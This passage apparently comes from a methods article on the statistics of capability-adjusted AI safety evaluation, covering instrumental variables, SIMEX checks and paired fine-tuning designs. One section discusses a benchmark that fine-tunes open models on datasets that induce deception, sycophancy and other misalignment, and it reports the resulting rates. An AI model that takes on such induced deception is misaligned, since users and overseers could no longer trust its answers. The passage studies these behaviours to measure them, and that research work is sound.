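That check covers only independent errors, because the noise SIMEX adds to one rating is unrelated to the errors in the others. The same model rated both the predictors and the outcome, so an answer that caused an error in one rating may have caused errors in others. The agreement figures also come from 100 excerpts chosen to give an even spread of ratings, which probably makes the ratings look more reliable than they are across all the answers. Ivey and colleagues repeated the analysis with Gemini 3.1 Pro and with reworded prompts, which gives some protection. Relevance ranked first every time, and clarity was not significant in three of the four versions.

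### One capability measure as an instrument for another

The instrumental-variable method needs two capability scores, C₁ and C₂, but no reliability. It estimates the slope of safety on capability as

$$b_{IV}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,C_2)}{\mathrm{Cov}(C_1,C_2)}.$$

If the errors in the two scores are unrelated to each other and to everything else, the numerator is β Var(θ), the denominator is Var(θ), and the ratio is the true slope β. C₂, called the *instrument*, can use a different scale from C₁ because changing its units multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

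Two benchmarks with shared errors make poor instruments, since the denominator then includes the covariance of the errors:

$$b_{IV}=\frac{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta)+\mathrm{Cov}(U,e_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)+\mathrm{Cov}(e_1,e_2)}.$$

Suppose true capability has a variance of 80, each score has an error variance of 20, and the errors have a covariance of 10 because some developers' training data contained questions from both benchmarks. Using one score as an instrument for the other gives an estimate that is 80/90, or 89%, of the true slope. Ordinary regression gives 80%, so the instrument removes less than half of the bias. If the errors were identical, it would remove none.

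Contamination could also be more common among developers who are careless about safety. In the second section's example, with a true slope of 0.5 and a covariance of −10 between the error and the other influences on safety, ordinary regression gave a slope of 0.3. Using the instrument raises the estimate only to 0.33 if both benchmarks have this problem. The two benchmarks' errors can also be negatively correlated, for example if developers who train heavily for one benchmark neglect the other. If the covariance between the errors were −10 and neither error were correlated with safety, the estimated slope would be 14% too steep.

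Researchers can reduce errors shared between benchmarks by choosing ones with different question writers, answer formats and software, and by using unpublished questions for at least one. Running MMLU and GPQA under the same protocol would be a weak choice because both are multiple-choice exams.

The instrument must also predict the other score well. Economists often ask for an F statistic above 10 when the other score is regressed on the instrument. Across 20 models, two benchmarks that correlate at 0.8 give an F of 32, but a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible among models of similar ability, gives an F of 6. Shared errors would raise F, so a high F doesn't show that the errors are independent.

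In the working paper *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, Espinal Maya (2026) applied the method to ratings by language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how much generative AI could help with each of 18,796 job tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated a fifth of them again. Using Sonnet's ratings as an instrument for Haiku's in a wage regression raised the main coefficient from 0.080 to 0.100. Espinal Maya treats the increase as a successful correction.

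However, the two models come from one developer and may well make the same mistakes. On 114 tasks that three models rated, Haiku's and Sonnet's ratings correlated at 0.77, while GPT-4o-mini's correlated with theirs at only 0.41 and 0.31. Espinal Maya concludes that models from one family make better instruments. The Claude models could equally share errors, in which case the correction is too small, though GPT-4o-mini may just be a noisier rater.

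Using the instrument changed a second coefficient from 0.048 to 0.041, slightly further from an independent estimate of 0.234, although the abstract also claims that these two agree.

### An errors-in-variables check on 9 and then 14 models

In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) studied three copies of one model debating multiple-choice questions. They call it a collapse when the majority starts with the right answer and ends with a wrong one. Before the debates, they challenged each model with counterarguments and recorded how often it changed its answer. Across 14 models, this flip rate had a rank correlation of 0.860 with the rate of collapse.

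The flip rate and collapse rate are both estimated from limited numbers of questions. Li and colleagues therefore recomputed the correlation 20,000 times, each time randomly shifting each model's flip rate by an amount based on its standard error and drawing a plausible collapse rate for each model.

| Models | Median correlation | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 0.733 | 0.550 to 0.850 |
| 14 | 0.842 | 0.776 to 0.886 |

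The paper states that the association "survives explicit measurement-error correction." But the procedure adds noise to estimates that are already noisy, which is the simulation step of SIMEX without the extrapolation step. The median correlation for 14 models is therefore slightly below the original, whereas Spearman's correction would have raised the correlation. The check does show that sampling error in the two rates is unlikely to have produced the association.

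It doesn't deal with error in the capability score. Li and colleagues used a model's accuracy before the debate as that score, and the adjusted correlation across the 14 models was 0.727. Their published correlations imply that accuracy and flip rate correlate at about −0.67. With that value, the formula at the start of this section gives an adjusted correlation of roughly 0.64 if the capability score's reliability is 0.8, and 0.53 if it is 0.7. The association remains positive, but six of the 14 models are from the Qwen family. After averaging within seven families, the adjusted correlation was 0.767, with a p-value of 0.088.

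A problem with the test set-up mattered far more than sampling error. Four Qwen models ran in a reasoning mode in which most responses stopped before stating a final answer, apparently because of a length limit, so the software guessed the answer from the text. With reasoning turned off, their collapse rates fell from 22–48% to 2–6%. The correlation across the 14 models fell to 0.623, well below the interval of 0.776 to 0.886. The correlation across families rose slightly, from 0.893 to 0.929, which still supports the broader finding. The interval left out this error, the largest one, because a correction can cover only the errors that researchers think to include.

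### Changing one thing within a model

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by comparing versions of the same model. Li and colleagues ran the open model gpt-oss-20b at low and medium reasoning effort. At medium effort, the share of correct majorities that collapsed fell from 3.1% to 2.2%, while accuracy before the debate rose from 69.2% to 74.6%. Someone deciding which setting to use needs no capability adjustment, because the gain in accuracy is part of the setting's effect.

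*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses a more elaborate version of this design. It fine-tunes eight open models on 13 datasets that may induce misalignment, such as insecure code or incorrect medical advice, and tests them on unrelated subjects. Twelve of the datasets have a control dataset with the same prompts but harmless answers. Each control model is trained with the same settings and random seed as its counterpart, so the two differ only in the answers they were trained on.

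Capability loss could imitate misalignment in four of the eight behaviors, because graders compare the response with a reference answer or fact. A model that has forgotten a fact may appear to hallucinate. The benchmark measures each change as a share of the room left for misbehavior to increase:

$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}.$$

A rise in the misbehavior rate from 20% to 40% gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. These are the average changes for the four behaviors, starting with the largest gap between the two versions:

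| Behavior | Trained on misaligned answers | Trained on control answers | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.127 |
| Average | 0.261 | −0.023 | 0.284 |

The misaligned versions lost 1.36 percentage points of capability on average and the controls gained 0.14, a small difference of 1.5 points. For that difference to explain the whole gap of 0.284 in behavior, each point of lost capability would have to raise misbehavior by 0.19 on this scale. At that rate, a loss of five points would raise misbehavior almost to the maximum. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.85 points, but its average change across all eight behaviors was only 0.217. Capability loss is therefore very unlikely to explain most of the gap.

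The benchmark's other argument is weaker. Changes in the four behaviors correlated with changes in capability at only −0.04 to −0.27, which suggests that capability explains little. But each capability test used 200 to 500 questions, so if models scored between 80% and 90%, the change in their average score could have a standard error of up to 2 points, as large as the typical change. Error of that size would weaken the correlations even if capability loss substantially affected the behaviors. The comparison with controls doesn't depend on these correlations.

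To see what such a pair identifies, write a_j for everything about model j that affects its behavior and that the fine-tuning leaves alone, and τ for the effect of the training answers. In raw misbehavior rates, the difference between the two versions is

$$(a_j+\tau_{\text{misaligned}})-(a_j+\tau_{\text{control}})=\tau_{\text{misaligned}}-\tau_{\text{control}}.$$

This comparison removes the effects of the model's size, original training data and developer, along with any lasting advantage the test software gives that model. The remaining difference is the effect of training on misaligned answers instead of harmless ones, for that model and training recipe. Some of that difference may come from the controls improving. For deception, their improvement accounts for about a fifth of the gap.

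Pairs don't remove every problem. The benchmark used one random seed per fine-tune, so its intervals leave out variation between training runs. It also excluded incoherent responses before calculating the rates, so the remaining responses may not be typical. Training on the 13 datasets lowered the share of coherent responses in every model, by 26.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B. Keeping only the pairs whose capability losses happen to match could bring back the bias that the design avoids, because training affects those losses.

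These pairs can't rank models from different developers by safety, because a ranking depends on a_j, which the subtraction removes. If one model's misbehavior rate rises from 10% to 28% and another's from 50% to 55%, the first has a change of 0.2 and the second 0.1, but the second misbehaves almost twice as often after the training. The benchmark's leaderboard, which runs from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, shows how far one recipe moved each model from its own starting point. The recipe modified the attention layers in only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, so the training may have had less effect on it than on the others.

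### What a report should contain

A report of capability-adjusted safety should start with the raw safety and capability scores for every model. Readers can then see whether a model with a good residual is safe, or is dangerous but less so than the regression line predicts. They can also redo the adjustment with another capability score.

Researchers should report the fitted equation or matching rule, the benchmarks in the capability score, and the reasoning settings and test software for both scores. They should also explain how they counted any cheating, refusals or invalid answers that affected either score. A specification curve can show whether other reasonable choices would change the result.

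The report should also state what reliability it assumes. An ordinary regression or partial correlation implicitly assumes that λ is 1. For the two safety tests in this section, a researcher could write that the partial correlation is 0.26 without correction, that it goes from 0.16 to −0.34 as the assumed reliability drops from 0.9 to 0.7, and that it changes sign at 0.8. This stops readers from treating 0.26 as evidence of a common safe disposition. The report should also say where the range of reliabilities comes from.

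Researchers should publish a dated list of the models in the panel, with their developers and, where known, their base models. The list should include models they tried to test but excluded, with the reasons. They should calculate intervals by resampling developers or using another method that accounts for similarities among related models. If a new model is more capable than any in the panel, they should note this next to its residual.
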